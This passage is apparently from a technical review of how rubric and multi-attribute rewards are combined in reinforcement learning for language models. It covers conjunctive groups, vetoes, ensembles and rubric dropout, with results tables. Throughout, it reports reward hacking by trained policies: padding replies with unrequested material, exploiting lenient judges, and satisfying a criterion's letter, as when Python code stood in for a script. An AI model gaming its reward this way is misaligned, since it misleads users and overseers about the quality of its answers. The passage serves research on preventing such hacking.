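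Grouping criteria removes the reward for naming an item, but deleting the key advice still lowers the total reward very little. One possible reason is that the untrained model's replies already failed most of the groups, so deleting advice could not lower the reward from those groups any further.

### Paying only for complete groups

The researchers call their method ProRubric. Let q_i be 1 if the reply meets a good criterion or avoids a pitfall, and 0 otherwise. If W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k, the reward is

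R = Σ_k (W_k / W) × (product of all q_i in group k).

If the policy meets the criteria independently of each other, a small increase in p_i adds this much per unit of probability:

(W_k / W) × (product of the other criteria's probabilities in group k).

Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria in four groups of five. In one group, the policy makes the right decision about emergency care only 10 percent of the time but meets each of the other four criteria 90 percent of the time. Under a sum, improvement on any criterion adds 0.05 to the expected reward per unit of probability. Under the conjunctive rule, improvement on the emergency decision adds 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.164, which is nine times the 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 0.018, for each of the easy criteria.

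The expected reward for a group is the product of its pass rates, so the pass rates have an elasticity of substitution of 1, as in the ρ = 0 case. Under a sum, the elasticity would be infinite.

ProRubric's groups correspond to phases of a medical consultation. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria became four groups: recognising an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the likely examinations, and communicating clearly. A language model sorts the criteria once, before training, and rewrites each group as a short paragraph. Each paragraph includes a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the reply contains. The emergency group, for example, fails if the reply presents the situation as non-urgent. The rewriting may add requirements that the original criteria did not state, so the researchers also tested groups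 that kept the original wording.

These are the main results for medicine, averaged over three training runs except for the untrained model:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Criteria grouped, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
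| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

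Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Shortening the replies recovered only 1.1 points, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Reweighting the criteria didn't help, even though it also removed formatting criteria and duplicates.

With the summed reward, a strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness but prevented most of the gain in coverage. ProRubric with a weaker penalty was a better compromise, scoring 6 points below the untrained model on appropriateness and 4 points above it on coverage.

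To check whether the training data were at fault, the researchers fine-tuned the model on replies that had scored well on rubrics. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. They conclude that the data are harmful only when used as an additive reward. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the model learned from good replies rather than from a judge's verdicts on each criterion. The fine-tuned model also did worse outside medicine. At 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered its score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 12 points.

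Appropriateness also falls when GPT-5.6-luna, a stricter judge, replaces DeepSeek as the evaluator. The untrained model scores 33.7, the model trained on the sum 14.4, and the model trained with ProRubric 20.3. Training on the groups with their original wording gives 22.4, which is higher than ProRubric's score, so the advantage of rewriting them is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether all-or-nothing scoring is what helps. Partial credit for each group worked about as well, as did asking the judge for one overall score from 1 to 10, and the researchers don't claim that a hard conjunction is better. In all these versions, the judge scores several criteria together. Even the version with unchanged wording asks for a single verdict on each group, whereas the formula multiplies separate verdicts. The experiment shows that scoring criteria one at a time and adding the results does harm here,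 but not whether the harm comes from the arithmetic or from the way the judge reads the reply.

Training with ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. ProRubric adds up the rewards for groups of criteria, so extra material can still raise the total by completing more groups. On a small set of 35 medical prompts, appending correct material that no criterion required raised the reward by 41 points under the sum and 49 under ProRubric.

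### Where the collapse did not appear

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, general dialogue and writing. To compare the four domains, they used one set of general criteria for appropriateness. These ask whether the reply puts the main request first, suits the user, leaves out unhelpful material, and separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how training changed this score, along with what two edits to the untrained model's replies earned under the sum:

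| Domain | Change after training on the sum | Change after ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Appropriateness fell the most in medicine, where the rubrics also gave the most credit for superficial mentions. In science, a criterion might require the derivation of a threshold energy, which a reply can't provide just by mentioning it. Appropriateness fell less in science, and the fall came mainly from the policy adding real but unnecessary explanation.

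In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered as well as how they were combined. Science rubrics averaged only 7.5 criteria, compared with 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the rubric's size.

Writing is the clear exception, and the researchers don't know why. They suggest that a writing policy may work new material into a text instead of adding it at the end. But when they compared additions of similar size, the reward depended little on where the new material appeared.

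Adding criteria can also suit the task. On ResearchQA, where the task is to survey scientific literature, the policy trained on the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric's policy scored 61.1. If the reader wants a comprehensive list, the other items are still useful when one is missing, so a sum is closer to what the reader values.

### Weak judges and incomplete rubrics

The preprint *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had already found that training on a rubric can make replies worse, and it offers a different explanation. Its researchers always summed the criteria and varied the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three stronger models then checked the verdicts. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority 83 percent of the time, and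 GPT-OSS-120B 92 percent.

The measure of scorer exploitation was the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. Criteria were newly credited if the policy had gained credit for them since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't increase over time. In medicine, the policy trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the policy trained with the strong judge improved until the end.

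Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. The most common, about a third of 53,447 cases, was marking a criterion with several requirements as met when the reply met only some of them. This may be a problem for ProRubric, which relies on a judge to decide whether a reply meets a whole group of requirements.

A panel of frontier models is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled replies, and measured how much less probable those replies became without the rubric. This gap shrinks as training teaches the policy to follow the rubric unprompted. In every run, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's scores kept rising after the panel's had peaked.

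Better judging solved only part of the problem. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge over the untrained model on 86 percent of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78 percent. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

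The researchers suggest that the rubrics left out too much. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90 percent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded a reply for including something, and less than 9 percent went to criteria that checked whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something undesirable. Training increased the share of inclusion criteria that replies met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share of truth and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly.

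This experiment never changed the aggregation rule, so it can't show whether a different rule would have helped. A better judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The evidence about incomplete rubrics is only correlational, and each setting had a single training run.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has the opposite limitation. It varied the aggregation rule and the evaluation judges, but used Doubao-mini to reward every policy trained on a rubric. A better training judge might have prevented part of the collapse. In the untrained model's replies, a judge from the same family as Doubao-mini accepted, and DeepSeek rejected, 28 percent of all the physicians' criteria. After training on the sum, this share rose to about 45 percent.

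One of their additional tests also supports the incomplete-rubric explanation. They added one criterion to every checklist: whether the reply answers the question, stays within its scope and suits the user. Under the sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it did with grouping. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1. Some gain was to be expected, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check and had as much weight as an average group. Still, the result shows that a more complete rubric can recover part of the loss without changing the aggregation rule.

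The explanations are compatible. Summing the scores rewards additions to a response at a fixed rate, an incomplete rubric lacks penalties for their side effects, and a lenient judge gives credit for additions that don't meet the criteria.

### Equal weights, unequal payments

How much a criterion adds to the reward also depends on how decisively the judge scores it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* studies graded scores, such as the judge's confidence that a reply meets a criterion. It defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the average score of replies that meet it minus the average score of replies that don't. The criterion's influence on the expected reward is its weight times its gain.

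Suppose a judge scores replies on one clear criterion and two vague ones, and the scores are added with equal weights. The judge gives 0.95 when a reply meets the clear criterion and 0.05 when it doesn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for each vague one. A reply that meets only the two vague criteria totals 1.25. A reply that meets only the clear one totals 1.75, so it ranks higher despite meeting fewer criteria. Meeting the clear criterion raises the total by 4.5 times as much as meeting a vague one.

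An obvious fix is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. The researchers tried this using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of reply groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another. Rescaling made the ranking worse in five of the six combinations of dataset and scoring method.

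One reason is that rescaling magnifies the judge's mistakes. Stretching a gain of 0.2 to 1 turns an error of 0.1 into one of 0.5. Unequal gains also help whenever the better reply happens to meet the criteria with larger gains. The original scores correctly ordered 99 percent of the pairs where the imbalance favoured the better reply, and 86 percent of those where it favoured the worse one.

### Rules for the most important criteria

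A developer can limit compensation without grouping the whole rubric, by letting only certain criteria cancel reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a preprint on models that answer questions about images, label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum, but it becomes zero if

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
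- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

A reply that scores 1 and 0.5 on the essential criteria keeps its reward, while one that scores 0.5 on both earns nothing, however well it does on the additional criteria. Among replies that keep their reward, a high score on one additional criterion can still make up for a low score on another.

Across 15 benchmarks, the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than training on the final answer alone, depending on the training data. But Yu and colleagues also added criteria for intermediate steps, changed how the judge extracted answers, and rescaled the scores within each group of outputs, so these results don't show how much the essential-criteria rule contributed.

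A *veto* cancels reward when a scorer detects a violation. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026, preprint) bases its vetoes on exploits that appear during training. At each step, a judge compares the policy's highest-scoring reply with a reference reply that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy seems to have exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a new one that forbids the exploit. For example, when a user asked for a sports broadcast script, the policy returned Python code because the rubric only required "a script". The new criterion required a broadcast script.

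The reward is then

R = (average score on all criteria) × (product of the scores on the new anti-hacking criteria).

Each anti-hacking score is 0 or 1, so one violation reduces the whole reward to zero. To test the veto, the researchers included the same kind of criteria in the average without multiplying by them. The table compares versions trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Base; higher scores are better:

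| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, average only | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Anti-hacking criteria in the average | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Anti-hacking criteria as vetoes | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Vetoes, no reference reply | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

The veto did better than the average on all three benchmarks, but without reference replies, the vetoes did worse than the fixed rubric on two of them. People agreed with 99 percent of the judge's decisions about exploits when it had a reference reply and with only 67 percent when it didn't. A mistaken veto forces the policy to avoid something harmless or even useful.

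A *one-sided veto* cancels less. In the preprint *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train image generators on three scores: predicted human preference, inclusion of the requested content, and absence of unwanted additions. They normalize each score separately, then add them. The model learned to put garbled text into images and to turn requested illustrations into photographs, so they built detectors for both.

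If a detector finds either problem, a positive preference score becomes zero and a negative one stays unchanged. Suppose an image has normalized scores of 1.5 for preference, 0.5 for requested content and −0.2 for unwanted additions. Its total drops from 1.8 to 0.3. Multiplying normalized scores by zero would wrongly raise a bad image's score of −1 to 0.

Avoiding the problem earns no reward under this rule. The alternative is to add the detector's verdict as a fourth score, which pays the policy for every image without garbled text and lets that payment make up for other faults. The researchers tried both with two preference models, and measured how often people's likely choice, as predicted by an AI judge, favoured the trained generator over the original:

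| Use of the detectors | Arena preference model | PickScore preference model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Added as a fourth score | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

Adding the verdicts did considerable harm, which the veto avoided. But the veto did no better than using no detectors, though it made clean text more often the reason for a win. Averaging the parameters of the generators trained with and without the veto raised the win rates to 66.0 and 62.6 percent. These results come from single runs.

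The detectors also need to be limited to relevant prompts, because photorealism is a fault in a storybook illustration but not in a photograph. When Ban and colleagues applied the vetoes to every prompt, the win rate with the Arena model fell from 63.5 to 55.9 percent, although it hardly changed with PickScore.

### What conjunctive rules cost

Requiring criteria together makes reward rarer. Suppose a policy meets each of ten criteria 70 percent of the time, independently. It meets all ten in only 2.8 percent of its replies, so about 80 percent of GRPO groups of eight replies contain no success and give the policy nothing to learn from. If the criteria are split into two sets of five, and meeting all of either set earns reward, the chance that all eight replies earn nothing falls to about 5 percent.

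ProRubric reports this problem when all the criteria are in a single group. In about two thirds of the GRPO groups, every response received the same reward. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 when the criteria were split into several groups, while appropriateness was about the same, at 36.9. The minimum rule in the mathematics experiments had a related weakness, since it gave no reward for a correct answer that was too long.

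Yes/no verdicts also produce ties between replies of different quality. In the study of reward gains, replacing Mistral-7B's graded scores with yes/no ones reduced the share of reply groups in exactly the right order from 75.3 to 31.4 percent. Combining several criteria into one verdict discards still more information, which is a reason to give partial credit when a reply meets only some of them.

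Requiring criteria together also increases the reward lost to judging errors. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of the criteria that replies meet, and its errors are independent. Under a sum, a perfect reply loses 5 percent of its reward on average. If a group has eight criteria and the rule multiplies their verdicts, a perfect reply loses the whole group's reward 34 percent of the time. Asking for one verdict per group avoids multiplying the errors, but one wrong verdict still removes the full amount. Even the judge that Yu and colleagues trained for this purpose judged 95 percent of individual criteria correctly but only 87 percent of whole responses, which had about three criteria each.

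Splitting the rubric into groups makes success more common and limits the damage from one error, but it lets success in one group make up for failure in another. In ProRubric's car-accident example, each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Recognising an emergency has a weight of 59 out of 233, and explaining the possible causes has 118, because more of the original criteria were about causes. A reply that fails to send the user to urgent care can still earn 75 percent of the reward if it passes the other three groups.

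## Whether more attribute scores make hacking harder

Scoring more attributes can also make a reward harder to hack. If the reward scores only helpfulness, a policy can pad its replies until they look thorough. But if padding falsely raises the helpfulness score by 0.3 and lowers a brevity score by 0.4, it reduces the equally weighted sum of the two. Adding scores also leaves fewer attributes out of the reward, and an optimiser tends to sacrifice those that are missing.

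How well an added score protects against hacking depends on the exploit. A brevity score penalizes padding because padding makes replies longer, but it doesn't penalize a short false claim that the helpfulness scorer rates highly. The brevity score also gives the policy a new way to earn reward, which Li and colleagues' models used by guessing in 8 or 9 tokens.

### Training one scorer on many attributes

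Zhang and colleagues argue that a reward with several attributes forces the policy to balance them, which makes it harder for a poor output to score well. In their method, a language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a *representation*. Two small output layers, or *heads*, compute scores from it. The preference head gives one overall score and is trained on pairs of responses in which the better one is labelled. The attribute head predicts ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training minimises the errors of both heads together, so the representation has to work for both.

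Both tests of the method were *out of distribution*, meaning the prompts came from a different dataset than the one used to train the reward model. One involved training Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter policy, with no KL penalty. The other used *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of up to 405 responses. In both tests, a larger gold model measured the true quality.

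The jointly trained model did better than every alternative in both tests. But using the preference head alone as the reward worked about as well as averaging the two heads. The policy never receives an attribute score in that setup, so the benefit must come from training the scorer on attribute ratings, not from adding attribute scores to the reward.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. The gold score rose steadily during reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n the combination did worse than the ordinary preference model alone. The researchers attribute this to the weak attribute model. Another method trains separate heads for quality and length, but separating out length didn't keep the gold score from falling during reinforcement learning.

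According to the attribute head's scores, training against an ordinary preference model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Training against the joint model's preference head raised all five. These scores aren't independent evidence, because the attribute head shares its representation with the preference head that the policy was optimising.

Accuracy at picking the better of two responses is a more direct check. These figures are for reward models trained on 400,000 preference examples from Unified-Feedback:

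| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Three such models combined | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Joint training, preference head | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

The last two columns show out-of-distribution results. Joint training helped greatly in one, but did no better than combining three models in the other.

The ordinary preference model with 7 billion parameters showed no clear hacking out of distribution, so the danger may be smaller for stronger reward models. The joint model also learned from extra labels, and the experiments don't show whether other extra labels would have helped as much.

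Their Theorem 1 explains why the preference head might be enough. Under several assumptions, including that attribute ratings as a whole tend to rise with preference, it shows that

average predicted attribute score ≥ c·(preference score) − ε

for constants c and ε. (This c is unrelated to the correlation below.) The limit applies only to the average. Correctness could fall by a point while verbosity rises by a point, and the inequality would still hold. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent one attribute from compensating for another.

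### When averaging removes errors

Several scores do make a reward more reliable if they all measure the same quality. Suppose n scorers judge correctness, each with an error that averages zero and has variance s². Let c be the correlation between any two scorers' errors. The sum of the errors has variance n·s² + n(n − 1)·c·s², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

error variance of the mean = s²·(1 + (n − 1)·c) / n

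In units of s², this gives:

| Scorers | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

Averaging four scorers with independent errors removes three quarters of the error variance of a single scorer, but if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only 15 percent. If each scorer has error variance s² and the errors of any two scorers have correlation c, adding more scorers can't bring the variance of the average below c·s².

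Optimisation makes scoring errors matter more, because picking the highest score favours outputs whose scores are too high. If 100 outputs are equally good and each scorer's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the highest score from one scorer is about 2.5s too high on average. If the scores are the mean of four scorers, the highest is about 1.25s too high when the scorers' errors are independent, and 2.3s when their correlation is 0.8.

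### Ensembles of reward models

A group of models that score the same thing is called an *ensemble*. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine five reward models, which they trained on the same data with different random seeds. They used the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the models. The example below, with invented scores, uses a multiple of 0.5, which worked best in their best-of-n tests:

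| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The mean prefers the bad response because one model's mistake outweighs four accurate scores. The other two rules prefer the good one.

In the best-of-n experiments, when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, optimising the mean eventually lowered the score from a larger gold model, while optimising either of the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent this decline. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

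Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used labels from people instead of a gold model and reached a less favourable conclusion about cautious rules for combining scores. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum was worse overall, although cautious rules did slightly better with small models on one summarisation task. How the ensemble's members differed mattered more than how their scores were combined. In best-of-n summarisation, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original policy's 85.3 percent of the time on average. This rose to 87.3 percent with an ensemble whose members differed only in their final training, and to 90 percent with one whose members were also pretrained separately.

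Even the more diverse ensembles had shared weaknesses. Training for helpfulness raised the share of replies containing lists to about 50 percent, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. In summarisation, training doubled the length of the output. All five models rewarded these changes, so taking the minimum of their scores didn't help. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves to unfamiliar outputs, where all the models err in the same direction.

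They also point out that Bradley–Terry models learn only score differences, so one model may score every response to a prompt lower than the others do, and the minimum is then always that model's score. They address this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

Taking the minimum over attributes differs from taking it over several models' ratings of the same attribute. If four models rate an answer as correct and a fifth doesn't, the disagreement is a reason to doubt the high ratings, but a low brevity score is no reason to doubt a high correctness score. Taking the minimum of brevity and correctness means requiring both, which in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments left long correct answers with no reward.

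### Why different attributes don't average out

The variance formula also applies to the errors in an average of different attributes, but the average no longer measures one quality more precisely. Suppose the true level of each attribute has variance v across outputs, each scorer's error has variance s², and the errors are independent. Adding four scores gives:

| Scores in the sum | Variance from true differences | Variance from errors | Ratio |
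|---|---|---|---|
| One score | v | s² | v/s² |
| Four scores of the same attribute | 16v | 4s² | 4v/s² |
| Four uncorrelated attributes | 4v | 4s² | v/s² |

Adding four scores of the same attribute quadruples the ratio of true differences to errors, while adding scores of four uncorrelated attributes leaves it unchanged. If the attributes tend to rise together, the ratio increases, but less than fourfold, so a multi-attribute reward gets some of the benefit of averaging. That benefit can disappear during training if the policy learns to raise one attribute without the others.

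Suppose a response is designed to exploit one scorer and gets 4 points more than it deserves. If that scorer is one of four that measure correctness, their mean rises by only 1 point, because the other three still score correctness accurately. If it is the only presentation scorer, the weighted sum rises by 4 times the weight on presentation. An accurate correctness score doesn't show whether the presentation score is wrong.

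Each added attribute also brings a scorer that may be flawed. Suppose each scorer independently has a 10 percent chance of being easy to fake. With one scorer, there is a 10 percent chance that the policy can fake the whole reward, and with 20 there is an 88 percent chance that it can fake at least one scorer.

If the scores are capped and equally weighted, each of the 20 scorers controls only 5 percent of the reward. On average two of them are flawed, so the policy can fake an expected 10 percent of the reward, the same as with one scorer. Using more attributes therefore replaces a small risk of total failure with a near certainty of partial failure. Without caps, the policy can put all its effort into one score that is easy to fake, as in the effort-budget example. If one AI judge scores every criterion, a trick that fools it on one may work on many.

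*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this problem. It examines rewards that combine several simpler scores and looks for each score's *proxy point*, the level beyond which raising it further lowers the evaluated quality. Moskovitz and colleagues found that the correlation between the scores significantly affects where these points lie. If a developer finds a safe level for one score by optimising it alone, that level may therefore be wrong once another score rises with it.

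Their remedy uses the proxy points as targets. Training adjusts the weights to bring each score to its target while keeping the policy close to the original model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapted the method to a single learned reward model, notes that the original version used several rule-based rewards and kept the adjustable weights between −1 and 1. A negative weight can push a score back down when it overshoots, whereas a cap only stops rewarding further increases. The developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality to locate the targets.

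### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A more recent method keeps the sum but makes each score a less dependable target. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026, preprint) removes a random fraction f of a rubric's criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. The reward is the weighted share of the remaining criteria that the output meets. All 16 outputs for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The name comes from *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

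Dropping criteria doesn't by itself change how much of one makes up for another. Suppose each criterion has the same probability, 1 − f, of staying, and the reward is the sum of the remaining scores without any rescaling. The expected reward is

(1 − f)·(w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK).

Dropping criteria shrinks every weight by the same factor on average, so the rate at which one criterion substitutes for another, w1/w2, stays the same. In any one step, a gain on a dropped criterion can't offset a loss on another, but averaged over steps the criteria are still perfect substitutes.

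Dividing by the total weight of the remaining criteria can change this. Take three criteria with weights 3, 1 and 1, and drop one at random. The heavy criterion carries 3/4 of the reward in two of the three cases and none in the other, for an average of 1/2. Each light criterion averages 1/4. The exchange rate between the heavy criterion and a light one falls from 3 to 2. Removing a heavy criterion leaves a smaller total, so the division increases the influence of the light ones. (With equal weights and a fixed number of criteria kept, the total never changes and neither does the rate.)

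Under GRPO, that particular division has no effect. Yang and colleagues prove that it cancels because every output in the group faces the same criteria. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which depends on the criteria that remain. Take the earlier group of four outputs with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, where one output is correct but long, one is wrong but brief, and two are neither correct nor brief:

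| Criteria kept | Advantage of the correct long output | Advantage of the wrong brief output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | +1.72 | −0.40 |
| Correctness only | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Brevity only | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Average when one is dropped at random | +0.58 | +0.58 |

Dropping one of the two criteria at random makes training reinforce the wrong, brief output as strongly as the correct one, even though correctness has nine times the weight. With both criteria, training would make the wrong output less likely. The three-criterion minimum rules out this extreme case. The training rubrics average about 30 criteria, so dropping half of them should usually change the standard deviation much less.

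If dropout leaves the average incentives almost unchanged, any benefit has to come from the noise that it adds. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the variance of an output's advantage is

f(1 − f) × (sum over criteria of w² × (output's score − group average)²).

Suppose one output leads its group by a point on a criterion with weight 4, and another leads by a point on each of four criteria with weight 1. Both have an advantage of 4 under the full sum. With f = 0.5, both advantages average 2, but the variance is 4 for the first output and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal for broad improvements than for exploiting one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

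### Whether dropout reduced hacking

Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, also scored the policy's replies to new prompts, using different rubrics. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full medical rubrics, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72 percent.

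The table shows the stronger judge's average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model | Medical, full rubric | Medical, 30% dropped | Medical, 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

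The policies trained with dropout still scored about as well on the full training rubrics, so dropout wasn't simply slowing training down. The gains were clearest in science, but even there the 8B model trained with half the criteria dropped fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric. The share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected went down from 37.3 to 29.5 percent, so much of the scorer exploitation remained.

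The medical gains are less certain. Almost every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran the 4B medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, no better than the 23.2 scored with the full rubric. The 3-point gap between these identical set-ups is as large as any medical gain in the table.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried *block dropout*, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across the six combinations of subject and model size. But the largest gain, for the 4B medical model, comes from a comparison with the weaker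 of its two ordinary dropout runs. In the other pair of runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

Dropout also barely raised the best score a policy reached during training. The 8B science model trained on the full rubric peaked at 67.5 percent, about 10 points above the average with dropout later in training. Stopping near that peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.
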